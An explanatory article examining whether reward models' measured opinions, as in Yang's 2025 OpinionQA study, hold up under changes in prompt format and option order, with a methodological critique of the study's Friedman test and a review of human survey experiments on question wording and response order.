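# Whether reward model opinion measurements survive changes in question wording and response order

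## How is an opinion read off a reward model?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a candidate response and returns a number, the reward score. A higher score means a stronger prediction that people will prefer the response. Developers use reward models to train language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Because the scores shape what chatbots learn to write, researchers have begun to ask whose views the scores favour. Since 2025, they have posed opinion-poll questions to reward models, treated the scores as answers, and compared these with the answers of different groups of people.

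People's answers to polls can shift when a pollster rewords a question or reorders the options. How much we should conclude from a reward model's measured opinions depends on whether they shift too.

### From human preferences to a number

The classic method of training on human feedback has three steps, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces to OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT model. Developers first take a model that only continues text and train it on example questions and answers until it follows instructions. They then have people mark which of several responses to the same prompt they prefer, and train a reward model on those choices. Finally, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring text more likely. Developers have since added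 other stages, notably reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and Lambert now counts human feedback as the part of a longer process that deals with style and hard-to-quantify preferences.

Developers usually build a reward model by adding a small layer to a language model. This layer converts the language model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number, the score. That state depends on both the prompt and the response, so in principle any change to either can change the score.

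The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects the scores to human choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the reward scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

where exp(r) is the number e raised to the power r. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives about 0.73, and a lead of two points about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model so that this probability is high for the choices people actually made. In practice it minimises −log P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over the comparisons.

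The right-hand form of the equation contains only the difference between the scores. Adding ten to both leaves the probability unchanged, so a reward of 3.2 means nothing by itself. A statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), concludes that one must either fix the scale by convention or interpret a reward model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces. Training compares responses to the same prompt, so the scores for each prompt could include a different constant that the training data would not reveal. A test of question wording should therefore compare how the options score relative to each other under each wording, rather than the score of "yes" under one wording with its score under another.

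### From scores to an opinion distribution

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) developed the method for polling language models. Their dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 questions from 15 polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, along with the answers given by the public as a whole and by 60 demographic groups. They use the word "opinions" for brevity and do not claim that a language model has any of its own. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Yang (2025) applied the method to seven openly available reward models, using 493 OpinionQA questions whose answer options fall on an ordered scale.

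The measurement starts with an item, which is a survey question and its response options. One Pew item asks how likely it is that robots or computers will do the respondent's type of work within 30 years. The options are that this will definitely, probably, probably not or definitely not happen. The researcher writes out the question four times, each with a different option as the answer, and the reward model scores all four texts.

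A function called the softmax then turns the four scores into shares that add up to one:

share of an option = exp(its reward score) / sum of exp(reward score) over all options of the item

These shares are the reward model's opinion distribution for the item. With two options, the softmax is the Bradley–Terry formula. With more, it matches an extension that Lambert calls Plackett–Luce, in which the same expression gives the probability that a response comes first when people rank the whole set. Under this reading, a share of 0.53 for "probably happen" predicts that people judging four responses would put this one first 53% of the time. The poll figure is the share of people who gave that answer about their own job. The method treats the two percentages as the same kind of quantity, although judging a response is different from holding a view.

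Human opinions are easier to measure than a reward model's. For each group, the researcher counts the respondents who chose each option, using the pollster's weights where available to correct for sampling bias.

Santurkar and colleagues compared the two distributions using the Wasserstein distance because it takes the order of the options into account. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of weight moved multiplied by how far it moves. Suppose everyone in a group answers "a great deal". A model that puts all its weight on "a fair amount" is then closer to the group than one that puts it all on "not at all", but several common distance measures would score the two models the same. To reflect the order, the method numbers the options 1, 2, 3 and so on. A hedging option at the end of the list, such as "neither good nor bad",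 gets the average of the other numbers, and refusals are excluded.

With N options, the largest possible distance is N − 1, which occurs when one side puts all its weight on the first option and the other side puts all of it on the last. Dividing by N − 1 and subtracting from one gives a number between 0 and 1 for each item, and the alignment score is the average over the set of items:

alignment score = average over items of (1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1))

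For options without a natural order, Yang replaced the Wasserstein distance with another measure, the Jensen–Shannon distance, and kept the rest.

In an invented example, the four answers to the item about robots receive rewards of 1, 2, 1 and 0, and a human group splits 0.10, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.15 across them. On an ordered scale, the Wasserstein distance is the sum of the gaps between the two distributions' running totals.

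| Option | Reward score | exp(reward) | Model share | Human share | Model running total | Human running total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely happen | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.197 | 0.10 | 0.097 |
| Probably happen | 2 | 7.389 | 0.534 | 0.40 | 0.731 | 0.50 | 0.231 |
| Probably not happen | 1 | 2.718 | 0.197 | 0.35 | 0.928 | 0.85 | 0.078 |
| Definitely not happen | 0 | 1.000 | 0.072 | 0.15 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 0.000 |

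Rounded to two places, the model's shares are 0.20, 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07. The gaps sum to about 0.405. Dividing by 3 gives 0.135, so the alignment score for this item is about 0.865.

That looks high, but scores near zero require two sides at opposite ends of nearly every scale, and real results bunch together. The nine language models that Santurkar and colleagues tested scored between about 0.66 and 0.84 against the various demographic groups. Differences between groups within one model were smaller still. OpenAI's early model ada scored 0.811 against very conservative respondents, 0.822 against moderates and 0.791 against very liberal ones. Researchers therefore distinguish absolute alignment, the size of the score, from relative alignment, the order in which it ranks the groups. A ranking that rests on two or three hundredths does not need much of a disturbance to change, unless the disturbance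 happens to move every group's score by the same amount. (The spread of a model's rewards also affects the score, because doubling every reward sharpens the softmax.)

### Why researchers turned to reward models

A chatbot asked for its view may decline to answer or give a reply that isn't among the options. Santurkar and colleagues avoided relying on generated text by reading the probability that each language model gave to each option's letter as the next token. However, OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the 100 most likely tokens, and that of AI21 Labs, the other company in the study, for only ten. When an option's letter was missing, the researchers had to use an upper bound for its probability. Some models also gave much of their probability to tokens that didn't match any option. The probability given to the explicit refusal option ranged from under 2% to 21%, compared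 with a refusal rate of about 1.5% among human respondents.

A reward model only scores the text a researcher supplies, so every option gets a number and the model cannot refuse or return a malformed answer. Yang gives this as the main reason for switching to reward models. The other reason is that a bias in the scores can pass into any language model trained on them.

Part of this gain comes from how the test is set up. Yang removed the refusal option from the items, so a tendency to reward refusals could not appear in the opinion results. The softmax also turns any four numbers into a probability distribution, even if they have nothing to do with the topic.

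### Where format still enters

Refusals are no longer a problem, but the researcher still has to decide exactly what text to score, including how to phrase the question. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) examined how ten open-source reward models scored every possible one-token response to value-laden prompts, and found that the scores depended significantly on how the prompt framed the question. It also found that reward models overvalue common tokens, which suggests that an option in everyday words could have an advantage over one in rarer words, regardless of their content.

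Prompts also differ in whether they list the response options. Yang mainly used a listed prompt, which shows the question, then the full numbered list of options, then the answer to be scored. An unlisted prompt shows only the question and the answer. Including the list changes what is being scored. "A somewhat good thing" is a mild reply to the question in an unlisted prompt, but in a listed prompt it is also the second of five options on a scale, so its score may partly reflect how well it copies an entry from the list. Response order can only matter in a listed prompt, since an unlisted one has no order to change.

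A prompt that lists the answer options can label them with numbers, letters or nothing, and can keep the pollster's order or shuffle it. Santurkar and colleagues kept Pew's order by default because it preserves the scale from one extreme to the other. That order also resembles what the human respondents saw, so a shuffled list departs from the conditions of the poll. A four-option question has 24 possible orders, which with three label styles makes 72 possible prompts for a single wording.

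A reward model's score can depend on the wording of an answer as well as its content. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) shows this with a reward model whose score researchers can follow token by token. When the question was about the capital of Italy, the reply "Rome" earned the highest final score. "It is Rome" scored lower because the score dipped during the two filler words, then rose sharply at the name. Adding the true statement that Rome is also known as the Eternal City also lowered the score, which then only partly recovered. A survey item has no correct answer that would raise the score again, so researchers could mistake this kind of difference between a terse option and a wordy one for a difference of opinion.

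### Reliability and construct validity

Social scientists use the term "construct" for a property that researchers can't observe directly and must infer from things they can observe, such as socioeconomic status or political ideology. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) introduces the idea with the simpler case of height. Each ruler reading equals the person's true height plus an error, because the ruler tilts or its marks are coarse. If the errors have no consistent direction, the average of many readings approaches the true height. But men and women both overstate their heights on dating websites, men by more, so averaging more profiles doesn't remove the error.

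Reliability is agreement between repeated measurements of the same thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures the property it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, define it for language model benchmarks as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about the target, and found that only 53.4% of the 445 benchmark articles they reviewed offered any evidence of it. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, link random error to reduced reliability and systematic error to reduced validity. For example, a person who always adds three centimetres to their height reports it consistently but incorrectly. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) calls reliability necessary but insufficient, since a benchmark can reproduce its score while missing much of what it was meant to measure.

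Repeating the same measurement, the usual test of reliability, is nearly useless for reward models because the same network gives the same text the same score, apart from tiny numerical differences. A more informative test is to reword the question or reorder the responses and check whether the distribution of opinions stays the same.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes item-specific errors, such as those from one confusingly phrased question, which a large set of questions can overcome. Averaging does not remove an error that every item shares. If a reward model added one point to whichever option came first, "definitely happen" in the example above would rise from 0.20 to 0.40. On a survey that always listed the most favourable answer first, the model would appear consistently optimistic. Shuffling the options would expose that error, but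 not a preference for any answer containing the word "probably". That preference could persist through every reordering, and through any rewording that left the options unchanged, even if it had nothing to do with robots or jobs.

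## What did the main study find, and how did it test its question format?

Yang published the study in November 2025 at EMNLP, a major natural language processing conference, in its proceedings. The seven reward models came from five developers, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Yang chose them for their high scores on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. All the runs took place between March and November 2024, so the results describe models that are now about two years old.

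Besides the Pew items in OpinionQA, Yang used three other datasets. PRISM contains people's conversations with chatbots and their ratings of the replies. BBQ and StereoSet test for stereotypes.

### How closely the models matched people

PRISM records people's ratings of chatbot replies, not their answers to poll questions. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) reproduces some of its records. In one, a participant asked whether Israel could use nuclear bombs in Gaza, then gave 79 points to a reply that said there was no evidence of such a plan and 60 to a reply that declined to advise. Those ratings mix the participant's views on Gaza with views on what a chatbot should write. A reward model learns to predict ratings of chatbot replies, so close agreement with PRISM participants is weaker evidence of shared opinions than close agreement with poll respondents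 would be.

Yang turned the PRISM conversations into multiple-choice questions and compared each model with all respondents combined. The larger of two Pythia models from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had the highest alignment score, 0.930. Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter model from the PKU-Alignment group, had the lowest, 0.732. The score depended more on the reward model than on the demographic group, and the pattern was similar for the Pew items. Yang suggested that more capable models might have better absolute alignment.

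Part of the gap between Beaver and Pythia may also come from how widely each model spaces its rewards. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026) evaluated 27 models but did not compare the size of score gaps across them, because each reward model has its own scale. The softmax does not correct for these differences in scale. In the previous section's invented example, halving every reward raises the alignment score from 0.865 to 0.912, and doubling every reward lowers it to 0.826, although the ranking of the answers stays the same.

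### Which groups came out on top

The order of the human groups varied less from model to model. For each reward model, Yang ranked the 60 OpinionQA groups by alignment, then averaged the ranks. People with incomes below $30,000, people with a high-school education and people from the American South came near the top. Hindus and Buddhists came last, just below very liberal respondents. Very conservative respondents ranked almost as low as very liberal ones, and Democrats and Republicans were adjacent in the bottom quarter. This order doesn't look like a political leaning, and a later section covers whether flat opinion distributions could produce it.

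Yang used Spearman's rank correlation to measure agreement between models. It equals 1 when two models put the groups in the same order, −1 when one order reverses the other, and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. The average over all pairs of models was 0.67. Within single categories, it ranged from 0.91 for income to 0.05 for US citizenship, with 0.83 for political party and 0.30 for ethnicity.

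The citizenship category has only two groups, citizens and non-citizens, so any two models must agree fully or disagree fully on their order. With seven models there are 21 pairs, and an average correlation of 0.05 arises only when five models rank the groups one way and two rank them the other way. Most of the models therefore share an order even though the average is close to zero. The 0.43 for gender corresponds to a split of six to one. A change of prompt format could move the citizenship average to either −0.14 or 0.43 by switching one model's order.

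To check that the groups' ranks differed by more than chance, Yang used the Friedman test. It works on a table in which every row ranks the columns. Here the rows are the seven models and the columns are the 60 groups. If the models ordered the groups at random, the ranks in each column would add up to roughly the same total. With n rows, k columns and column totals R, the statistic is

Q = 12 / (n × k × (k + 1)) × (sum of R² over all columns) − 3 × n × (k + 1)

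Q is zero when all the totals are equal and reaches its maximum, n × (k − 1), when every row has the same order. Yang's Q was 295.7 out of a possible 413, with p below 0.001.

This adds nothing to the correlation of 0.67, because one figure follows from the other:

average Spearman correlation = (Q / (k − 1) − 1) / (n − 1) = (295.7 / 59 − 1) / 6 = 0.67

(Yang's appendix also attaches a statistic of 295.73 to PRISM, describing it as a comparison of the models' reward distributions. It is probably the OpinionQA figure, carried over by mistake.)

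The p-value treats the seven models as independent, but they provide fewer than seven separate pieces of evidence because some share origins. Three come from OpenAssistant, and two of those build on the same family of language models. A shared base can give reward models similar biases. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested ten reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, using 54 variants of questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. Llama-based models gave relatively higher ranks to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical preference data.

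*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (2025), by other researchers, audited several reward models across nine attributes, including age, gender and ethnicity, and also found that they agreed with some groups significantly more than others. This supports Yang's general finding, though not the particular order of the 60 groups.

### Stereotypes and steering prompts

Yang's stereotype tests give some idea of what the seven models could do. Each BBQ item has a short context, a question and three answers, including one that the answer is unknown. Beaver never gave the "unknown" answer its top score, whereas the smaller Pythia model tended to prefer it. After Yang removed that answer, Beaver chose correctly between the other two 45% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

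StereoSet gives each text a stereotyped, an anti-stereotyped and an unrelated continuation. Beaver and two of the OpenAssistant models showed no clear preference among the three. Yang was sceptical of models that reward absurd text, and suspected that small reward models may lack the ability the task requires. Ghazaryan and Dönmez got different results from five newer models, four of which scored a coherent stereotyped continuation above an irrelevant one in 87% to 95% of pairs. If a model can't distinguish coherent text from irrelevant text, its opinion distribution may have little to do with the question.

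Yang also tried to steer the models by adding demographic information before each question, covering 12 traits such as age, income, religion and political ideology. There were three kinds of steering prompt:

- A biography gave a description in the first person, such as "I was born as a female."
- A portrayal prompt told the model to answer as if it belonged to the group.
- A question-and-answer prompt put a survey question about the trait, followed by the answer, before the real item.

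Steering is meant to move a model's answers closer to those of a target group, for example by telling it to answer as a very conservative person. On the Pew items, most models matched the target group better without the steering text. Yang measured the change with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. The effect sizes were 0.086 for biographies, 0.148 for portrayal and 0.064 for question-and-answer prompts, and about 0.1 is usually considered small. All three were statistically significant, but even tiny shifts are when there are thousands of comparisons.

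Steering could have changed the reward scores even though the effect size was small. If it improved the match for half the groups and worsened it for the other half, the changes would cancel out. The stereotype results suggest that the added text did affect the scores. With steering, Beaver and LLM-Blender, another of the seven models, became more likely to reward stereotyped continuations, while OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model became less likely to do so.

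The steering results also affect how to interpret a format test. Telling a person to answer as somebody with different politics should change many of their answers. If that instruction barely changes a reward model's scores, their stability when the options are labeled with letters instead of numbers is less impressive, because much of the prompt may have little effect on the scores.

### One item in 265 format groups

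Yang used a single prompt format for the main results and justified this with a check on one Pew item, AUTOLKLY_W41, the question about robots and jobs from the previous section. The check varied four features of the prompt.

| Feature | Variations |
|---|---|
| Display | Unlisted or listed prompt |
| Style of the options | Plain list, numbered or lettered |
| Order of the options | Pew's order, or a random order, with at most five random orders |
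| Added labels | "Question:", "Choice:" and "Answer:", each present or absent |

Style and order apply only to prompts that list the response options. The main study's prompt listed them in Pew's order and used all three labels. No variation changed the wording of the question or options, so the check covers response order and layout but not wording.

Yang counted 265 "prompt format groups", each combining a format with a particular reward model and steering text. Even without steering, three styles, six orders and eight combinations of labels make 144 listed prompts for one model, or about a thousand for all seven. The 265 groups can therefore cover only some of the combinations, and Yang does not list which.

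A Friedman test across these groups failed to reject the hypothesis that the ranks had the same distribution in every group. Yang concluded that reward rankings are robust to formatting. The appendix does not report the test statistic or a p-value. It also does not report how often the top-scored answer changed, which would have been easier to interpret.

A test that finds no significant difference does not show that there is none, because it can miss a real effect if it has too few observations or is designed to detect the wrong kind of effect. A claim of robustness would require deciding in advance how much change is tolerable and then showing that the actual change is smaller.

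A single item cannot represent all 493. If format changed the ranking of the answers on 90% of the Pew items, an item picked at random would still have a one in ten chance of showing no change. The robot question also has four options with simple parallel wording, whereas the example Yang uses to illustrate the main format has five, including a long "neither good nor bad" option at the end.

Ghazaryan and Dönmez found that changing the prompt can greatly affect a reward model's accuracy on questions with known answers. Their standard prompt used the same general question for every item and put the moral scenario in the response. In one set of items, the correct choice was the more pleasant of two situations. INF-ORM-70B, which had the best RewardBench score of the five models they studied closely, chose correctly only 41.7% of the time. When the prompt asked for a pleasant situation, its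 accuracy rose to 69.3%. On properly matched pairs about everyday moral judgements, an explicit instruction raised its accuracy from 39.4% to 99.6%. These changes go further than adding a label, because they specify the task. Still, anyone using only the standard prompt would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model's ethical judgement, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez warn against that reading.

### What the Friedman test could have detected

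Yang does not specify what the table's rows and columns represent, and the meaning of the result depends on this.

The description of the hypothesis, equal rank distributions "across groups", suggests that the format groups were the columns and the four answers were the rows. In that arrangement, the test asks whether some formats give generally higher ranks than others. But every format gives out the ranks 1, 2, 3 and 4 exactly once, so none can be higher across the board. Take two formats that produce opposite orders:

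| Answer | Rank in format A | Rank in format B | Format with the better rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely happen | 1 | 4 | A |
| Probably happen | 2 | 3 | A |
| Probably not happen | 3 | 2 | B |
| Definitely not happen | 4 | 1 | B |

Within each row, the test gives the format with the better rank a 1 and the other a 2. Both formats total 6, so with n = 4 and k = 2,

Q = 12 / (4 × 2 × 3) × (36 + 36) − 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 − 36 = 0

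The best answer has become the worst, yet the statistic is the same as it would be if the format had no effect. No two rankings of four answers can raise Q above 1 in this arrangement, but Q must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Adding formats does not solve the problem. If 265 formats each ordered the answers at random, Q would stay close to zero, while the significance threshold would be about 303.

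(Yang may have entered the raw rewards instead of the ranks. The test would then ask whether some formats raise the scores of all four answers together, which has no bearing on their order. Seven models with different scales would probably have produced a significant result, so this seems less likely.)

The alternative is to make the four answers the columns and the format groups the rows. Yang's test of the demographic groups also put the things being ranked in the columns. With this layout, a stable ranking would produce a large statistic, up to 795 if all 265 groups agreed, and the threshold is only 7.81. By the conversion formula given earlier, an average correlation of just 0.006 between the groups' rankings would be enough to cross it. Failing to reject would therefore mean that the test found no consistent order among the answers, which is the opposite of robustness. Even then, the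 formats might not be the cause, because the groups also mix seven reward models and several steering texts, any of which could have changed the order.

So the reported result does not support Yang's conclusion under either arrangement, and it doesn't show that the rankings are fragile. With formats as columns, the test was almost certain to give this result however the reward models behaved.

### Do only the rankings matter?

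Yang defends the method more generally by arguing that training depends on how responses rank. Rewards may vary in size between formats or models, but any two reward models with the same rankings will lead to the same trained language model.

That is true of some uses. For example, a developer might generate ten responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward. Doubling all the rewards would not change which response the developer keeps.

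For reinforcement learning, the claim is too strong. Christian and colleagues, whose group included Yang, give the standard formula for the language model that training aims at:

probability after training = probability before training × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets the weight of the reward relative to a penalty for moving away from the original model, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose that two responses start out equally likely and β is 1. If the better response leads by one point, the trained model gives it 73% of the time. If it leads by three points, the model gives it 95% of the time, even though the ranking is the same. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt makes no difference, and this is the only part of the defence that holds. A developer could rescale the rewards before training, but this would not remove uneven gaps between them.

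The defence has a second weakness. Training uses the ranking of responses by reward, but Yang's main finding, about relative alignment, concerns the ranking of human groups by alignment score. Those scores come from the softmax, which uses the size of the rewards. The invented example can be extended with a second human group, most of whom chose "probably happen", with a split of 0.05, 0.75, 0.15 and 0.05.

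| Rewards | Alignment with the first group | Alignment with the added group |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 1, 0 | 0.865 | 0.921 |
| 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.912 | 0.848 |

Halving the rewards keeps the answers in the same order but reverses the order of the two groups. A format that only compressed the scores could have the same effect on a real item, and even a valid test of answer rankings would not detect it. Yang's check could not show whether such shifts would remain after averaging over 493 items, because it used one item and did not recompute the alignment scores.

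Yang acknowledges part of this in the paper's limitations section, noting that the main experiments used only one multiple-choice format. Yang reports no major sensitivity to the prompt on the one item tested, and names robustness to formatting and tests of newer models as future work. In 2026 Yang, who publishes as Elle, reported related evidence from English texts that differed in dialect but not in meaning. Reward models gave higher scores to isolated words specific to African American Vernacular English than to those specific to Standard American English. In full passages of reasoning, however, they penalised dialect by amounts that depended on the task and the model.

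## What do wording and order experiments with people show?

Since the 1940s, survey researchers have tested how question format affects people's answers. People do hold opinions on many subjects, so these experiments show how much answers can change with the format even when the respondent has an opinion.

### The split-ballot experiment

In a split-ballot experiment, the pollster divides the sample at random and gives each half a different version of a question. The halves should hold much the same mix of opinions, so if their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the difference comes from the question. Asking the same person both versions in one interview is a poor test, because people remember their first answer and may try to be consistent.

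In the most famous example, from 1941, Donald Rugg asked half of his sample whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. According to *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013), the share who said "no" to forbidding the speeches was 21 percentage points higher than the share who said "yes" to allowing them. The two shares should have been equal, because anyone against forbidding the speeches should be in favour of allowing them.

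Krosnick and Schuman (1988), in *Attitude Intensity, Importance, and Certainty and Susceptibility to Response Effects*, repeated the test in December 1983 as part of a ten-year series of telephone surveys of American adults. Of the 261 people who got the "allow" question, 63% would allow the speeches. Of the 242 who got the "forbid" question, 81% would not forbid them. Opposition to the speeches was therefore 37% under one wording and 19% under the other. The standard error of the gap, which measures how far chance alone would typically move it, is

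√(0.63 × 0.37 / 261 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 242) ≈ 0.039

or 3.9 percentage points. The actual gap of 18.6 points is nearly five times as large, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (A reward model can score both versions without remembering the first, so a wording test on one needs no random halves and has no sampling error of this kind.)

A split-ballot experiment tests only whether two versions of a question give the same results, not which version is better. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, explain that researchers can, at least in principle, check an answer about someone's hourly pay against another source, but no such source exists for an opinion.

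### Agreeing, sitting in the middle and not knowing

Krosnick and Schuman ran the same kind of test on other features of a question. They reported results separately for people with stronger and weaker views, but the percentages below combine the two groups.

| Answer | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions (1975) | Agree or disagree with this statement: 56% | Choose between individuals and social conditions: 41% |
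| Penalties for using marijuana should stay the same (1976) | Option not offered: 10% | Option offered: 23% |
| Oil will be used up in about 15 years (1982) | Interviewer reads this answer first: 15% | Interviewer reads it last: 28% |

The change to the crime question turned a majority into a minority. Researchers usually attribute this to acquiescence, a tendency to agree with a statement regardless of what it says. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser, who ran many of the standard experiments on question form, tested this explanation by reversing the statement. Kalton and Schuman report that 59.6% agreed that individuals were more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reversed statement, that social conditions were more to blame. Unless many people neither agreed nor disagreed with the reversed statement, a majority agreed with it too.

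Acquiescence cannot explain Rugg's result, where people said "no" too often. The direction of the bias depends on the words, so a pollster cannot remove it by subtracting a fixed amount of agreement. Kamoen and colleagues report that most earlier studies of other pairs of opposites had found too much agreement. They mostly found no consistent difference between the two wordings in their own 12 experiments, in which Dutch readers rated texts using 13 pairs of opposites. But for five pairs, people were more willing to reject the negative word than to accept the positive one. Readers rated a text 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was.

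Kamoen and colleagues summarise an earlier meta-analysis by Holleman that found a large average forbid/allow effect, but the effect varied widely between studies, and some found the opposite effect. The result for one question is therefore a poor guide to the result for another. Similarly, a reward model that fails a polarity reversal on one question could pass it on another.

Offering a middle option increases the share of people who give a middle answer, by 10 to 49 percentage points in the experiments that Kalton and Schuman review. In Schuman and Presser's experiments, the extra middle answers came proportionately from both sides, so the balance between the two sides stayed the same. The balance did change in two of three similar experiments by Kalton and his colleagues.

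Many people will also give an opinion on something they know nothing about. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30% of respondents took a side. When the question offered "no opinion" as an answer, that share fell to 10% or less. Asking people first whether they had an opinion was a stronger filter, and it typically raised the share of "don't know" answers by 20 to 25 points. A reward model would return an opinion distribution whether the question was about an obscure law or about abortion.

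Some wording changes also change the meaning of the question. Krosnick and Schuman asked whether people favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun, and in another version added that such a law might interfere too much with gun owners' rights. Support was 1 to 8 points lower with the added argument across several surveys. Someone who changes sides after hearing a new argument is not being inconsistent, so only wording changes that preserve the question's meaning fairly test whether opinions are stable.

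### Why early options gain on paper and late ones in speech

When people choose an option more often because it is near the start of a list, researchers call this a primacy effect, or a recency effect if the option is near the end. In their paper, Krosnick and Schuman draw on a theory of both effects that Krosnick had developed with Duane Alwin.

Early options have an advantage when people read a list, for three reasons. People judge later options against the first ones. They also give the first options more thought, because by the end of the list their minds are full of earlier entries, and much of that thought goes into finding reasons to choose those first options. Finally, many people satisfice, which means they settle for the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one.

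When an interviewer reads the response options aloud, hearing the second option interrupts any thought about the first. The longest pause usually comes after the last option, which is also the freshest in memory, so respondents should choose late options more often. The oil question in the table above fits this explanation.

The 1984 General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, tested the prediction for printed lists. Interviewers showed people a card with 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. The card listed the qualities in the usual order for 905 people and in reverse order for 446.

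| Quality | Position in usual order | Chose it | Position in reverse order | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has good manners | 1 | 26.4% | 13 | 10.1% |
| Is honest | 3 | 65.7% | 11 | 48.4% |
| Has sound judgment | 5 | 38.6% | 9 | 40.8% |
| Is considerate of others | 11 | 24.9% | 3 | 39.5% |
| Is a good student | 13 | 6.5% | 1 | 16.4% |

Honesty came first in both orders, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh and consideration rose from sixth to third. The effect was generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the satisficing explanation predicts. Order made almost no difference when the same people, now familiar with the list, chose the three least important qualities. The sample was not split perfectly at random, since the group that saw the usual order was better educated, but the researchers argued that this probably made the effect look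 smaller than it was.

Spoken lists have given less consistent results. In four experiments that Kalton and Schuman describe, the option read first gained about two points. Other researchers found no effect. A reward model doesn't get tired or wait for an interviewer to pause, so any order effect it shows must have a different cause.

### Stored attitudes and constructed answers

The traditional view is that people already have attitudes toward policies and report them when asked. On this view, answers vary because survey language is vague and people have trouble matching their attitudes to the options. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse proposed instead that many people have no real attitude on abstract issues and choose almost at random to oblige the interviewer.

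Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, rejected both explanations. They proposed that most people hold a mixture of reasons for favouring one side or the other, called considerations, and answer by averaging whichever ones come to mind. Recent thoughts, including those prompted by earlier questions, come to mind more easily. One teacher they interviewed wanted more government spending because schools were in crisis. A month later, the teacher wanted less because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

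Their theory predicts how often a person should repeat an answer. Suppose 80% of someone's considerations favour the liberal side, and each answer depends on one consideration drawn at random. The chance of the same answer in two interviews is then 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. It falls to 0.5 if the person's considerations are evenly divided and rises to 1 if they all favour one side.

Drawing more considerations makes answers more consistent. If the first person draws three and follows the majority, the chance of a liberal answer rises to 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896. The chance of giving the same answer twice is then 0.896² + 0.104² = 0.81. People who often think about an issue should therefore be more consistent than people who rarely do, even if both have the same mix of considerations.

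Zaller and Feldman tested this by interviewing people twice, a month apart, and asking them to explain their thinking. When people explained themselves after answering, those whose remarks all favoured one side repeated their answer 87% to 96% of the time, depending on the issue. Those whose remarks were evenly divided repeated it 50% to 59% of the time, but there were only 7 to 11 such people per issue. The comparison is partly circular, because anyone who changed sides and then justified both answers would have divided remarks. When people discussed the issue before answering, the difference was smaller, with 73% to 88% repeating their answer if their remarks were one-sided and 54% to 63% if they were evenly divided. Zaller and Feldman attribute the smaller difference to coding errors, but less circularity would also reduce it.

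In *Cognitive Processes Underlying Context Effects in Attitude Measurement*, Tourangeau and Rasinski (1988) combine the two views. They describe an attitude as a network of beliefs in long-term memory. To answer a question, a person interprets it, retrieves some of the relevant beliefs, forms a judgment from them, and fits that judgment to one of the options. The beliefs a person retrieves may vary even when the network is stable.

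Wording can also matter at the first of these steps. Tourangeau and Rasinski asked about the Monetary Control Bill, an obscure proposal in Congress. 27.5% of people favoured the bill after a block of questions about inflation, compared with 12.5% after unrelated questions. Apparently some people thought it was a measure against inflation. On another unfamiliar issue, the effect disappeared when the question explained the issue.

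### Which items should be unstable?

All these theories predict unstable answers about things people have barely considered, such as the Monetary Control Bill. Their predictions differ for issues people care about deeply but have mixed feelings about. If people look up a stored attitude, strong feelings should keep their answers stable when the wording changes. If they construct an answer when asked, they can care deeply and still answer differently depending on which reasons come to mind.

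Some evidence favours the view that people construct their opinions when asked. Zaller and Feldman describe an experiment by Tourangeau and colleagues in which earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 percentage points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue and considered it very important. Other people's answers did not move.

Krosnick and Schuman tested whether strong views protect people from the effects of question changes. In 27 experiments, they asked people how strongly they felt, how certain they were or how important the issue was to them. On average, changing the question shifted the answers of people with strong and weak views by almost the same amount. In 1983, the gap between the "forbid" and "allow" wordings was 17.0 points among people who were very certain and 18.9 among the rest. The one clear exception was the middle option, which attracted many more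 people with weak views than with strong ones.

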